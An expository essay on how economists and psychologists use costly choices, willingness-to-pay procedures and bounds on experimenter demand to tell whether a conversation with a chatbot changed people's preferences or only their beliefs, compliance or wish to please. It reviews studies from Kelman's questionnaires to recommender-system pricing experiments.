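# Can costly choices show whether an AI changed what people want?

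## What agreement after a conversation can mean, and why a price might help

A costly choice is a decision in which a person gives up money, effort or time to get what they say they want. Economists use such choices to check what people report about themselves, and researchers who study the influence of AI systems have begun to use them too. People who have just talked with a chatbot often say they agree with it, but they give up nothing by saying so. They might say it because they have a new want, because they have a new belief about the facts, because they already held the view but hadn't had a chance to express it, or just to be polite. Telling these reasons apart is an old problem in the study of persuasion, and anyone who runs an influence evaluation (a test with human participants of how far an AI system changes beliefs, preferences or actions) needs a way to do it.

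### Four explanations for one answer

Suppose Ruth, a paid participant in an online study, talks with a chatbot for ten minutes about a charity that restores peat bogs. She has never donated to the charity. After the conversation, the researcher asks whether she supports its work, and she ticks "strongly support".

She may have ticked the box because it seemed expected. Compliance means going along with a request or an expected answer without coming to want the thing. She may be obliging the researcher, who set up the conversation and pays her for her time, rather than the chatbot. Psychologists and economists use the term "experimenter demand" for the pressure participants feel to do what they think the researcher hopes for.

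Ruth may instead have come to believe something new. If the chatbot told her that a small donation restores far more bog than she had thought, her choices can change while her tastes stay the same. This is belief change whether the claim was true or false.

Ruth may also have cared about peat bogs already without anyone ever having asked her. In that case, the conversation had the same effect as a canvasser's visit. This is called mobilisation, which means getting people to act on a view they already held.

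The remaining possibility is preference change, a lasting change in what a person wants while their beliefs about the options stay the same. In this case, Ruth knows exactly what she knew before, but a square metre of restored bog matters more to her, and it still does a month later.

Several of these can happen at once, but they call for different remedies. A correction can undo a false belief, and compliance may end when Ruth closes the browser window. Neither the correction nor closing the window helps if the chatbot has changed what she wants.

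### Tastes and beliefs

Some economists would remove preference change from the list altogether. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They thought an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, however well hidden. Advertising was an awkward case for them, since most people would probably agree with the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who had written that the central function of modern advertising was to create desires.

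Stigler and Becker replied that a household wants a product only for what it can make with it, such as nourishment or social prestige, and that how much it expects to make depends on what it believes about the product. In their simplest version, the household obtains Z = g × x, where Z is the amount of the thing it wants, x is the quantity of the product, and g is the amount of Z that each unit of the product yields. If a unit of the product costs p, a unit of Z costs p/g. Advertising raises g by leading the household to believe, "correctly or incorrectly", that it gets more out of each unit. This lowers p/g, so Z looks cheaper and the household wants more of it, with the same tastes as before.

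Their subject was consumer goods, but the same arithmetic applies to Ruth's choice. Suppose she thinks a 40p donation restores 5 square metres of bog, which is a price of 8p per square metre. If the chatbot convinces her that the same 40p restores 35 square metres, the price drops to a little over 1p. She may well give now when she would not have before, even though her fondness for bogs has not changed.

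Stigler and Becker conceded that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and defended it as more useful than the alternative. It is also so flexible that a determined theorist can use it to redescribe almost any lasting change in what people choose. For example, when a person comes to love music by listening to it, Stigler and Becker say that the listener has built up skill that makes each further hour more rewarding, while their tastes stay constant. An experimenter can still take a rule from their work, which is to find out what a person now believes before concluding that a conversation gave them a new taste.

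Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, start from the complaint that rational choice theory usually takes preferences as fixed and rarely explains where they come from. In their model, a person's preferences over some options depend on which properties of those options are "motivationally salient", meaning that they actually move the person. Preferences may change as new properties become salient. Ruth may have known for years that rare birds nest on peat bogs without it ever affecting a decision about money. Ten minutes of talk about birds could make it affect her next one, even if the chatbot told her nothing new.

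This means preferences can change through a mechanism separate from belief change. It also shows why the definition includes the word "lasting". Something salient at the end of a conversation may no longer be salient by the evening, and a passing shift of attention matters much less than a change in what somebody wants.

### Kelman's three questionnaires

Social psychologists approached the problem by studying compliance. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) describes an experiment from his doctoral research more than fifty years earlier. He gave seventh-grade pupils a message about comic books that contradicted their opinions, then had them write essays giving their own views. He pressed one group to agree with the message and offered them an attractive, assured reward for doing so, while he left the other group much freer. The pupils under pressure conformed more in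 their essays, but questionnaires from before and after showed that the freer pupils' attitudes had moved further, even among those whose essays had not conformed.

The better-known experiment is in Kelman's *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (1958). Kelman wanted to know whether a message produces only public conformity or private acceptance as well. He explained on the opening page that his reason was practical, since nobody can predict what people will go on to do without knowing how deep a change is.

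By then Kelman distinguished three processes instead of two. In compliance, a person accepts influence to get a favourable reaction from someone else. In identification, the person accepts it to maintain a relationship that is part of how they see themselves, as a pupil may with an admired teacher. In internalisation, the person accepts it because the content fits values they already hold. Kelman predicted that people would express opinions adopted through compliance only when the influencer could observe them, opinions adopted through identification whenever the relationship was on their mind, and internalised opinions whenever the subject touched the relevant values.

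To test this, he played Black first-year college students tape-recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. Each student heard one of four speakers. One seemed to have power over things the listeners needed, another seemed attractive, another seemed credible, and a control speaker seemed low in all three qualities. The students then filled in three questionnaires, one under the speaker's surveillance, one in private with the speaker still in mind, and one in private without the speaker in mind.

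The results matched the prediction. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a changed opinion when that speaker could see their answers. Students who had heard the attractive speaker also showed one in private, as long as they had the speaker in mind. Students who had heard the credible speaker showed a changed opinion regardless of whether the speaker could see their answers or was on their minds.

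Kelman varied the speaker and inferred the process from the conditions in which people expressed the opinion, rather than observing the process directly. In a 1961 essay, reprinted in *Foundations of Communications Theory* (Sereno and Mortensen, 1970), he also warned that the three processes seldom occur in pure form outside the laboratory. Later researchers have nevertheless relied heavily on his idea of testing whether a change is real by removing the audience, then the reminder, and asking again. The simplest way to remove the reminder is to let time pass, so Kelman's last questionnaire is an early source of the delayed check, a second measurement days, weeks or months after the conversation.

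Identification deserves more attention here than it usually gets. Anonymous answers guard well against compliance but not against identification. On Kelman's account, someone who has come to treat a chatbot as a confidant might hold its opinions sincerely, even in private, while the conversations are fresh, and drop them later.

Kelman's scheme does not separate changes in preference from changes in belief. Internalisation, the deepest of his processes, sounds like preference change, but much of it is belief change. He wrote that it occurs when a message reorganises a person's view of which means lead to which ends. The person's values stay the same, but they see a new way of serving those values, which is very close to what Stigler and Becker said about advertising. A student who still held the credible speaker's opinion on the last questionnaire had certainly done more than comply, but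 the questionnaires could not show whether the student now wanted something different or only believed something different.

### Answers with money attached

People paid nothing to answer those three questionnaires, and Ruth paid nothing to tick the box. Economists prefer tasks that are incentive-compatible, meaning that people do best by reporting or acting on their true preferences. A hypothetical question ("would you give 40p?") is not incentive-compatible because the answer has no consequences.

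A recent experiment on AI assistants shows how such a task works and bears on whether choices are worth collecting. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions telling an AI how to choose for them. Afterward, the participants made 13 new choices themselves. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices from the old ones, and another predicted them from the written instructions.

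To set the bonus, a random draw picked one of four sets of decisions on the new lotteries, then one decision from that set. The participant received whatever the chosen lottery paid. One set contained the participant's own choices. The AI made the choices in the other three, using the participant's old choices for one, their instructions for another, and whichever of the two they had preferred to hand over for the third. Because any decision could determine the bonus, nobody could gain by picking a lottery they liked less or by writing careless instructions.

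The AI predicted 74% of the new choices correctly from a person's past choices, 71% from the person's written instructions, and 65% with no information about the person. As few as two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the full instructions. The problem seems to have been how people wrote the instructions, because accuracy was 73% when the AI wrote the description itself from the same 13 choices. Participants were also poor at judging which source was more accurate. Excluding those for whom the two tied, 56% gave the AI the more accurate source, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

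The gap is a modest three points, and lotteries are a narrow subject, but the result is interesting because participants had money at stake in their answers and no obvious reason to flatter anyone. People describe their own wants imperfectly even when they are trying, so Ruth's account of herself could be unreliable even if she isn't being polite. Unlike the participants, Ruth has also just spent ten minutes hearing the case for one of her options, and a wish to please may affect what she chooses as well as what she says.

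### What a price measures

A small model makes this precise. A person takes an option when

v + d > c

where v is the option's value to them given their beliefs, d is what pleasing someone is worth to them, and c is the cost. Ruth's tick in the box had a cost of zero, so any d above zero was enough to produce it.

Suppose the researcher now offers to send a donation to the bog charity if Ruth gives up 40p of her bonus. Study pay that a participant gives up for an option or a cause is called a forgone bonus. If the donation is worth nothing to her and pleasing the researcher is worth 10p, the sum is 10p and she refuses. If the donation is worth 35p and pleasing the researcher is still worth 10p, the sum is 45p and she accepts. In these two cases the price works as hoped, because Ruth refuses when she would only be agreeing out of politeness. It works less well for some other values of v and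 d.

| Value of the option (v) | Value of pleasing (d) | v + d | When it is free | At a cost of 40p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0p | 10p | 10p | accepts | refuses |
| 35p | 10p | 45p | accepts | accepts |
| 35p | 0p | 35p | accepts | refuses |
| 0p | 45p | 45p | accepts | accepts |

Someone who values the donation at 35p and has no wish to please anybody refuses, as does the polite person who does not want it at all. Someone who does not care about bogs but would pay 45p to avoid disappointing the researcher accepts. A costly choice puts a price on the sum of v and d without separating them. Incentive compatibility does not solve this problem, because Ruth's best strategy is to act on everything that matters to her, which may include the researcher's good opinion.

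Finding the highest price at which she would still take the option gives more detail but has the same limit. That price, her willingness to pay, equals v + d.

A second measurement can solve this problem by setting an upper limit on d. If Ruth accepts at 40p, v is greater than 40p minus d. If the researcher has good evidence that d is at most 10p, her acceptance shows that the donation is worth more than 30p to her. If d could be as high as 45p, her acceptance shows almost nothing about what the donation is worth to her. Researchers can get this upper limit from a demand treatment, in which they deliberately hint or ask that people act in a given direction and measure how far their choices move.

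They also need a comparison group, because people differ in v before they talk to any chatbot. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), a field experiment that tested Stigler and Becker's ideas and reused their title, found considerable differences between people's preferences at a single point in time, which is evidence against the claim that tastes are much the same in everyone. If people who talked with the chatbot will pay 45p on average and people who did not will pay 12p, the conversation has added 33p to v + d. If it can have added at most 10p to d, it added at least 23p to v.

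Even then, v combines what Ruth believes her donation will achieve with how much she values that result. She may still value a square metre of bog at 1p but now believe that her donation restores 35 of them. Or she may still expect it to restore 5 square metres but now value each at 7p. Both come to 35p, so the researcher can't distinguish them by varying the price, and has to ask what she believes or give everybody the same figure before they choose. The donation may also have been worth 35p to her all along. In that case, similar people who never used the chatbot should accept the offer as often as she does, so the comparison group has to receive it too. If the value did rise to 35p this afternoon, it may be back at 5p in a fortnight, and the researcher would have to repeat the offer to find out.

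## What people pay for songs and products after an automated recommendation

Online shops were recommending products for years before chatbots could hold a conversation. The software they use, called a recommender system, predicts how much a person will enjoy an item, mostly from past ratings by that person and others. Its recommendations are meant to increase sales, and people predictably click on them. It is harder to find out whether they also change how much people think an item is worth. The best-known study of this asked people to name prices for songs.

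### Why an honest price is the best answer

Ruth has no reason to report accurately the most she would pay for a song if the question is hypothetical, and she has a reason to understate it if she will be charged whatever she names. Economists avoid both problems with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, published in 1964.

1. Ruth states the highest price she would pay.
2. The researcher draws a price at random.
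3. If the draw is at or below her stated price, she buys the song and pays the drawn price. If it is higher, she keeps her money and goes without the song.

Her answer determines whether she buys the song, but not how much she pays. If the song is worth 30p to her, she gains 30p minus the price if she buys it, and nothing if she doesn't.

| Price drawn | She states 10p | She states 30p | She states 50p |
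|---|---|---|---|
| 5p | gains 25p | gains 25p | gains 25p |
| 20p | 0 | gains 10p | gains 10p |
| 40p | 0 | 0 | loses 10p |
| 60p | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She cannot gain by misstating what the song is worth to her. If she says 50p instead of her true 30p, the outcome changes only when the draw lands between 31p and 50p, and she then pays more than the song is worth to her. If she says 10p, the outcome changes only when the draw lands between 11p and 30p, and she then misses the song at a price she would have accepted.

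The penalties for misstating a value are small, though. If every whole-penny price from 0p to 99p is equally likely, Ruth earns an average of 4.65p by answering honestly, 2.55p by saying 50p and 2.75p by saying 10p. Overstating by only 5p costs her an average of 0.15p. A participant who is careless or wants to look keen to the researcher can give an answer several pence from the truth and lose almost nothing.

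Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, used the procedure to measure demand for an AI tool. Their 577 American participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward each time it succeeded. The mean bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People presumably liked 50 cents as much after five errors as after one, so the lower bids almost certainly reflect what they believed about the tool.

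The bids also fell less than the expected value of using the tool. A chance at the reward is worth 45 cents if the tool fails once in ten attempts and 25 cents if it fails five times in ten, a difference of 20 cents, but the bids differed by only 6 cents. However, participants had to write their own prompts, so some may have doubted their own ability as much as the tool's.

### Random stars and the price of a song

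Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay*, ran three laboratory experiments with 169 college students in all. Participants first rated at least 50 songs, which the researchers could use to predict their tastes. They then saw songs they did not own, each with a rating of one to five stars, which they believed was the system's prediction for them personally. They could buy songs by naming a price between 0 and 99 cents.

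In the first experiment the stars were random. In the second, the researchers took real predictions from a standard algorithm and added an error of up to one and a half stars in either direction. In both, participants could choose whether to play a 30-second sample of each song, so some may have relied on the stars instead of listening. The third experiment used random stars again but prevented this by requiring participants to hear the sample before naming a price.

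The percentages below are from the team's article for MIT Sloan Management Review, *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* (2018), and the figures in cents are from the online appendix to the journal paper. The last column shows how much more people offered for a song when the algorithm's prediction, based on their earlier ratings, was one star higher.

| Experiment | Stars shown | Sample | Rise in price per extra star shown | In cents | Cents per star of predicted liking |
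|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random | optional | 12–17% | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | real, with added error | optional | 10–13% | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| 3 | random | compulsory | 8–12% | 2.0 | 8.5 |

In the first experiment, a meaningless star changed what participants would pay by more than half as much as a star of predicted liking. In the other two, it changed it by about a quarter as much. Hearing the song did not remove the effect and may not have reduced it. The estimates of 3.5 and 2.0 cents have standard errors of roughly 0.9 and 0.7 cents, so a difference of that size between two separate groups could easily be chance. Participants in the third experiment also did not detectably learn to ignore the stars as they worked through the songs.

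The stars may have raised what people would pay without giving them a new taste, although the team wrote that recommendations shape preferences. Thirty seconds is a small part of a song, so someone who trusts the system could reasonably take the stars as information about the other three minutes, or about how the song will sound on the tenth hearing, and pay more for that reason. Others may have felt that they ought to like a song the system had picked for them. In the earlier model, in which a person accepts when v + d > c, the stars raised v + d, but the experiments do not show which term rose or why.

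### What researchers have found since

These experiments are dated in one sense, because the algorithm compared patterns of ratings between songs and its stars came with no explanation, whereas a present-day assistant can argue for its recommendation at length. Within its own setting, however, the effect has held up well. In their 2022 review, *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, the same four researchers reported that adding one false star to a prediction shifts people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars for films, television programmes, songs and jokes. The review puts the effect on what people would pay for songs at almost 20% per star. That is more than any of the three experiments showed in the team's earlier account, so the smaller numbers are safer to quote.

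The review also reports that people rated items higher after seeing them in a list of top picks with predicted ratings, but not after seeing the same kind of list without ratings. If recommendations worked by making people like the items more, the list alone should have raised their ratings somewhat. This suggests that the effect depends a good deal on how people choose a number, at least when they rate things. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with prices.

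Zhang and Bockstedt studied how the price people will pay for one product changes when a shop recommends others alongside it. They found that the effect depends on the type of recommendation and on how close the customer is to buying, according to *Why online recommendations make it easier to hit "buy"* (Emory Business, 2021).

A much larger experiment with real purchases found no significant effect of recommendations on choices. In *Songs of a Future Past*, Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018) gave 1,107 participants, nearly all of them university students, a budget of €1.98 and a choice of ten hit songs from 1968 at €0.99 each. Some saw star ratings, some saw download counts, and some saw a recommendation after their first purchase. None of these significantly changed any song's share of the downloads, although a song's position on the screen did. The researchers argue that participants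 did not need shortcuts because they had only ten songs to explore and spent about 17 minutes doing so.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the third experiment of 2018, in which the effect persisted even when people had to listen to the songs. It may matter more that the two teams measured different things. A shift of two or three cents in how much a person values a song will show up in the price they state, but it will seldom change which two songs out of ten they like best. The stars in the larger experiment also followed the songs' actual popularity in a control group, so they mostly recommended songs that people were already inclined to buy. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that the influence is real but fairly weak.

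### Prices that come from nowhere

Everything so far assumes that people already have a price in mind to report. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) gives strong reasons to doubt this. In one experiment, which they also describe in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, the researchers offered business students products such as wine, chocolates and computer equipment. They turned the last two digits of each student's social security number into a price in dollars, asked whether the student would buy the product at that price, and then asked for the most the student would pay. Students with numbers in the lowest fifth offered an average of $8.64 for a bottle of Côtes du Rhône, while those in the highest fifth offered $27.91. The digits held no information about the wine, but they acted as an anchor, the psychologists' term for a starting number that pulls later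 answers towards it.

The title pairs "arbitrariness" with "coherent" because the prices were consistent with one another. Once people had put a value on one thing, they valued other things sensibly in relation to it, and offered more for what was plainly better or larger. To an outsider, the pattern would have looked like the result of stable tastes. Ariely and colleagues also found that experience with a product did not weaken the effect. A project page from the MIT Media Lab, *Arbitrary Coherence in Behavioral Economics*, describes this as imprinting, with preferences malleable until a person makes a first decision and largely fixed afterwards.

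The main objection to reading a higher price as a new taste is that merely hearing a number can raise the price someone names. If a chatbot mentions that most supporters give £5, Ruth may offer a larger donation without caring any more about the bog. Her first price may then stick, so that a researcher who asks again a month later finds a lasting difference that began with the chatbot's number. One could still call that a preference change, since she is now willing to give up more money with the same beliefs about bogs. But if she had no settled price to begin with, it would be odd to say that the conversation replaced one want with another.

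There are several replies to this objection, but none fully answers it. First, the song experiments are an unusual case of anchoring. Participants saw between one and five stars and answered in cents, so they could not simply give a number close to the one on the screen. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), a later study by the same team, compared seven ways to display ratings and found that a match between the rating scale and the answer scale adds to the bias but does not account for all of it. A looser kind of anchoring, in which any high score suggests a high price, remains possible.

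Random assignment is a better defence. If everyone in a study sees the same anchor, it pulls both groups in the same direction, so a difference between them still has to come from the treatment. But the researcher cannot trust the size of the difference in pence. In the earlier case, people who talked with the chatbot would pay 45p and people who did not would pay 12p. If the researcher had first asked both groups about a higher price, the averages might have been 90p and 24p. The effect would have doubled from 33p to 66p, although the first group would still have offered 3.75 times as much as the second. Random assignment also does not protect against an anchor inside the conversation itself, like the remark about £5.

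The most recent reply, *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences ...* (Lee, Mazar and Morewedge, 2026), concerns context more broadly. It reports 22 studies that changed an irrelevant feature of a decision and compared the effect on people's choices with the effect on the prices they named. In one study, people could have two macarons now or three in a week, and 43% chose three. When both options were delayed by almost a year, 88% did. Among people who named prices instead, 76% put the higher price on three macarons in the near case and 88% in the distant one. With lottery tickets and real money, 93% preferred the more extreme of two lotteries when they chose which ticket to receive, but 58% kept it when they chose which to give up. Prices favoured it at similar rates in the two cases, 93% and 90%.

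Their explanation is that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost, which weakens the influence of the particular situation. If so, prices should lose their advantage when the options' features have little to do with what such things sell for. Lee and colleagues tested this with two flats and a decoy, a third flat meant to make one of the two look better. When the descriptions included the date of the last renovation, which tracks rents, the decoy raised the favoured flat's share from 19% to 43% in choices but had no significant effect on prices. When the descriptions gave only the commute and the distance to a supermarket, the decoy raised that share from 49% to 65% in choices and from 48% to 57% in prices, and the two methods no longer differed reliably.

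Influence evaluations often concern things whose market price few people know, such as a square metre of restored bog, or things that have no market, such as opinions. Lee and colleagues looked mainly at which option people priced higher, whereas the social security numbers shifted the overall level of prices. A student may offer $9 or $28 for the same bottle and in either case offer more for a better one. An evaluation can therefore put more weight on whether people come to price the chatbot's favoured option above another than on how much its price rises.

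### What a baseline adds

The price people name after a recommendation does not show what they wanted before it. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) measured people's risk preferences before recommending anything. The 284 American participants in the final sample first stated the smallest sure amount they would accept instead of a lottery with an even chance of $10 or nothing. A random draw then determined whether they got the lottery or a sure amount, following the same logic as the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure. Schleef calculated each person's risk aversion from their answer, and two algorithms used it to select and rank lists of new lotteries for that person.

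One algorithm put the lotteries in the order the person should like them. The other balanced the person's interests against those of a platform that has to pay the winnings, and scored each lottery as

(CE/10)^(1−ω) − EV/10

where CE is the sure amount that the person would find as good as the lottery, EV is the lottery's average payout, and ω is the person's aversion to risk, with zero meaning indifference to it. Take someone with ω = 0.5 and two options, a certain $5 and a coin toss between $5 and $10. The coin toss can never pay less, so anyone should prefer it. But it scores 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, while the certain $5 scores 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21, and the biased algorithm ranks the worse option higher because it is cheap.

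Participants made ten choices with each algorithm, knowing them only as Algorithm 1 and Algorithm 2. They took the top item 45% of the time from the better algorithm and 21% of the time from the biased one, so they adapted. But the lotteries they chose from the biased algorithm's lists were still worth about 57 cents less per round to a person indifferent to risk.

Schleef then gave everyone a dollar and a slider. Leaving the slider in the middle cost nothing and gave each algorithm an even chance of running the last ten rounds. Each percentage point in either direction cost 2 cents, so certainty cost the whole dollar. On average, participants spent 14 cents more on getting the better algorithm than on avoiding it. Moving from an even chance to certainty cost a dollar but was worth only about 29 cents, half of 57 cents, to a person indifferent to risk. Schleef calculated that nobody, whatever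 their attitude to risk, stood to gain enough in winnings to justify moving the slider. The better algorithm did not save people time either, and how much each person had gained from it explained almost none of the variation in what they paid.

The baseline measurement shows that the biased algorithm's list steered people away from what they already wanted, and that what someone will pay for an automated adviser is a poor measure of how well it serves them. Without the baseline, an observer would have seen only that people with the biased algorithm picked cheaper lotteries and that people on average paid something for the other algorithm. The observer might have concluded that the first group had cautious tastes and that the payments showed what good advice was worth.

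Schleef did not repeat the first task at the end, so the experiment does not show whether twenty rounds of steering changed anyone's attitude to risk. With a second measurement, a researcher can subtract each person's starting point, which can also make small effects easier to detect. If prices have the same variance σ² before and after, and the two correlate at ρ, the change has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.8 that is 0.4σ², so the study needs only 40% as many people as one that compares final prices alone with the same precision. Below a correlation of 0.5, subtracting makes the estimate less precise.

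Coherent arbitrariness can also hide changes here. Someone who has just priced a song at 20 cents may stay near 20 cents when asked again, either to be consistent or because the first answer has become an anchor, and a real change would then look smaller than it is. Both Schleef and the song researchers avoided this by taking the baseline on different items from the ones people later chose or priced.

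## How far people will pay to please a researcher

In the earlier model, Ruth accepts an offer when v + d > c, where v is what the donation is worth to her and d is what pleasing someone is worth to her. To infer v from her choice, a researcher needs an upper limit on d, and can look for one by deliberately provoking the wish to please.

De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) did this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people, reported in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. Most participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, and about 3,000 came from a panel chosen to resemble the American population. The experiments covered 11 standard tasks. Participants split a dollar with a stranger, invested in a risky project with known or unknown odds, chose between money now and money in a week, reported how many heads they had flipped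 and earned 10 cents for each one reported, or pressed two keys for ten minutes with or without pay. The other four tasks were the two roles in the trust game and the two in the ultimatum game. In both games, one player sends or offers money and the other responds.

A sentence in the instructions set these experiments apart. In the weak demand treatment, it was a prediction: "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will give more" than they normally would. In the strong treatment, it was a personal request: "You will do us a favor if you give more" than usual. Other participants read the same sentences with "less" instead of "more". The prediction was honest because of its clumsy wording: "these instructions" included the hint itself, and the researchers really did expect people who read the "more" version to give more.

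### How two hints bracket a choice

Call a the amount a person would give if they did not care what the researchers wanted. Nobody can observe a directly, because even without a hint people may guess at the purpose of a study and act on the guess. What the researchers can observe is a⁺, the average gift after an upward hint, and a⁻, the average after a downward one. If the method works, the true figure lies between them:

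a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

This requires people, on average, to follow a hint rather than defy it. De Quidt and colleagues checked by having 999 people do a task twice, first without a hint and then with a strong one. About 65% changed their behavior in the way the researchers asked, 30% did not change it, and 5% changed it in the opposite way.

The hint must also tell people at least as much as the study has already given away. Score a participant's belief about what the researchers want from −1 (certainly less) to +1 (certainly more). Suppose the design suggests "more", and the participant thinks there is a probability p that this signal is genuine and not just noise. A downward hint then arrives, which they trust with probability q. Their belief becomes

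(p − q) / (1 − pq)

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, the result is −0.24, so the participant thinks the researchers want less and a⁻ falls below a, as it should. If q is only 0.2, the result is +0.11, so the participant still leans towards giving more than they want to and a⁻ is no longer a safe lower limit.

Finally, the hint must change only what people think the researchers want, not how they see the task. This is plausible when the task is splitting a dollar.

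These are the average gifts, in cents, when participants had a real dollar to divide:

| Treatment | Asked or expected to give less | No hint | Asked or expected to give more | Width of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 32 | 31 | 38 | 6 |
| Strong | 25 | 28 | 43 | 18 |

The results with weak hints imply that people with no wish to please the researcher would give between 32 and 38 cents, or between about 29 and 41 cents after allowing for sampling error. The average gift without a hint falls just outside the narrower range, but chance could explain the gap. Under these assumptions, the wish to please can have shifted gifts made without a hint by at most the width of the narrower range, which is 6 cents for the weak hints.

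Whether to believe the 6 or the 18 depends on how obvious an ordinary study makes its purpose. For comparison, de Quidt and colleagues looked at five earlier dictator games (the economists' name for this task) in which other researchers varied the participants' anonymity or the presence of a foreigner. Those changes reduced giving by about 21% on average. Swapping an upward hint for a downward one reduced it by 17% with weak hints and 42% with strong ones. The weak hints therefore have about as much effect as the influences they are supposed to bound, which leaves little margin for safety.

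Random assignment does not solve the problem, since the treatment may itself tell people what the researcher wants. Someone who has just spent ten minutes hearing about peat bogs can guess why a donation offer follows, and someone who has spent them discussing recipes cannot. The bracket for a treatment effect has to allow for the worst case on both sides:

lowest effect = a⁻(treated) − a⁺(comparison)
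highest effect = a⁺(treated) − a⁻(comparison)

In the key-pressing task, people who earned a cent per 100 points scored 541 points more than people who earned nothing. To find the lowest estimate of this effect under the strong treatment, de Quidt and colleagues compared paid people they had asked to slack off with unpaid people they had asked to work hard. The paid people still scored more, about 1,800 against about 1,620, a difference of 177 points. The highest estimate was 949. With the weak hints, the estimates ranged only from 530 to 588, so pay almost certainly makes people work harder, and the wish to please explains little of the difference.

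Across all 11 tasks, the weak brackets had an average width of 0.13 standard deviations, and in most tasks the researchers could not distinguish the width from zero. The strong brackets averaged 0.6 and ranged from 0.23 to 1.06. In their 2017 working paper, the same three economists led with the strong treatments and saw "significant potential for bias". In the published version, they led with the weak ones and judged typical demand effects "probably modest". Both statements are fair, because people hardly react to learning what a researcher expects but react a good deal when asked for a favour.

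### Does real money make people less obliging?

If cost screens out compliance, people should follow a hint less readily when doing so costs them money. De Quidt and colleagues could test this because they randomly assigned some participants to play for real or imaginary money. With the strong request, the gap between people asked for more and people asked for less was about half a standard deviation under both conditions, differing by less than 0.01 standard deviations. With the weak hint, the gap was 0.07 wider with real money, which is well within chance. Real stakes clearly did not remove the response to the strong request, but the standard error on that comparison is 0.08, so they may have reduced the response by as much as a third without the experiment detecting it.

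In that game, people who read the strong upward request gave away 15 cents more of their own money than people who read no request, so putting a price on a choice may not filter out politeness.

The form of the choice probably matters here. Participants used a slider, so they could buy approval a few cents at a time. A flat offer like Ruth's, to give up 40p or nothing, does not allow this. The result is therefore stronger evidence against stated prices and donations where people choose the amount than against fixed prices set well above what approval is worth to them.

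The key-pressing task is more encouraging. The strong request moved unpaid people's scores by about 600 points and those of people paid a cent per 100 points by about 170, so even this small wage made people far less responsive. The weak hint did not produce the same pattern. Paid people also pressed faster to begin with, and each extra press is harder for someone already going quickly, which may explain some of the difference.

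De Quidt and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixed results. A dollar may be too little to make people stop and think, or paying people may make them more eager to return the kindness. They also used the key-pressing data to estimate how much participants valued pleasing the researcher, and found it equivalent to a raise of 0.2 to 0.3 cents per 100 points. For a typical score of 1,900 points, the lower figure comes to about 4 cents for ten minutes' work. That is an average, and some participants would presumably pay much more. Even so, it suggests that a moderate price deters most people who only want to please the researcher, whereas the few seconds it takes to sign a petition deter hardly any of them.

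### Other attempts to provoke demand

In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) at the University of Pittsburgh tested whether a dishonest researcher could use such requests to create or destroy a finding. They gave eight paid decisions to 236 students and to participants recruited online, 756 from Mechanical Turk and 732 from Prolific. Some participants read, in red type, that they would do the researchers "a favor" by taking a higher or lower action than normal. The decisions included naming prices for lottery tickets under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure and dividing $20 (less for the online groups) between themselves and a food bank.

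The upward request raised the students' choices by 0.10 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant, and the downward request had no detectable effect. The online participants moved by 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations in the direction requested. The team then tested whether giving groups opposite requests could undo a known result. Matching each donation dollar for dollar normally raised what the food bank received from a student by $7.65. When students with a match were asked for less and students without one were asked for more, the difference was still $6.20.

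No combination of requests eliminated or reversed a real effect in any of the three groups, but the requests produced false effects online in a comparison where the true difference was about zero. The online samples were three times as large as the student sample, and in a large enough study even a tiny shift becomes statistically significant. This matters for influence evaluations, which often look for small effects in thousands of people.

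The students may have been indifferent because their stakes were about five times those of the online groups. But they were also a different kind of participant, and their smaller number makes the estimates less certain. The Pittsburgh wording may have played a part as well. "A higher action" is a vaguer request than a bigger gift to another person, which could help explain why even the online groups responded less than those of de Quidt and colleagues. The Pittsburgh team mentions changes in who uses Mechanical Turk, differences in design and better quality controls as possible reasons.

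The evidence on opinions is similar. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them the hypothesis in advance. In one, participants chose between news articles, and the researchers said they expected people to pick outlets friendly to their own party. Knowing the hypothesis did not make people more likely to confirm it in any of the five experiments. Mummolo and Peterson then offered a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk the bonus inflated one effect by 14 percentage points and another by about five, but it did nothing in samples from a commercial survey company.

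Inattention is part of the explanation. A large share of participants could not pick out the hypothesis from a list a few minutes after reading it. People who missed the hint cannot act on it, so a null result of this kind is weak evidence of what attentive people would do. De Quidt and colleagues found that attentive members of their representative panel responded more strongly.

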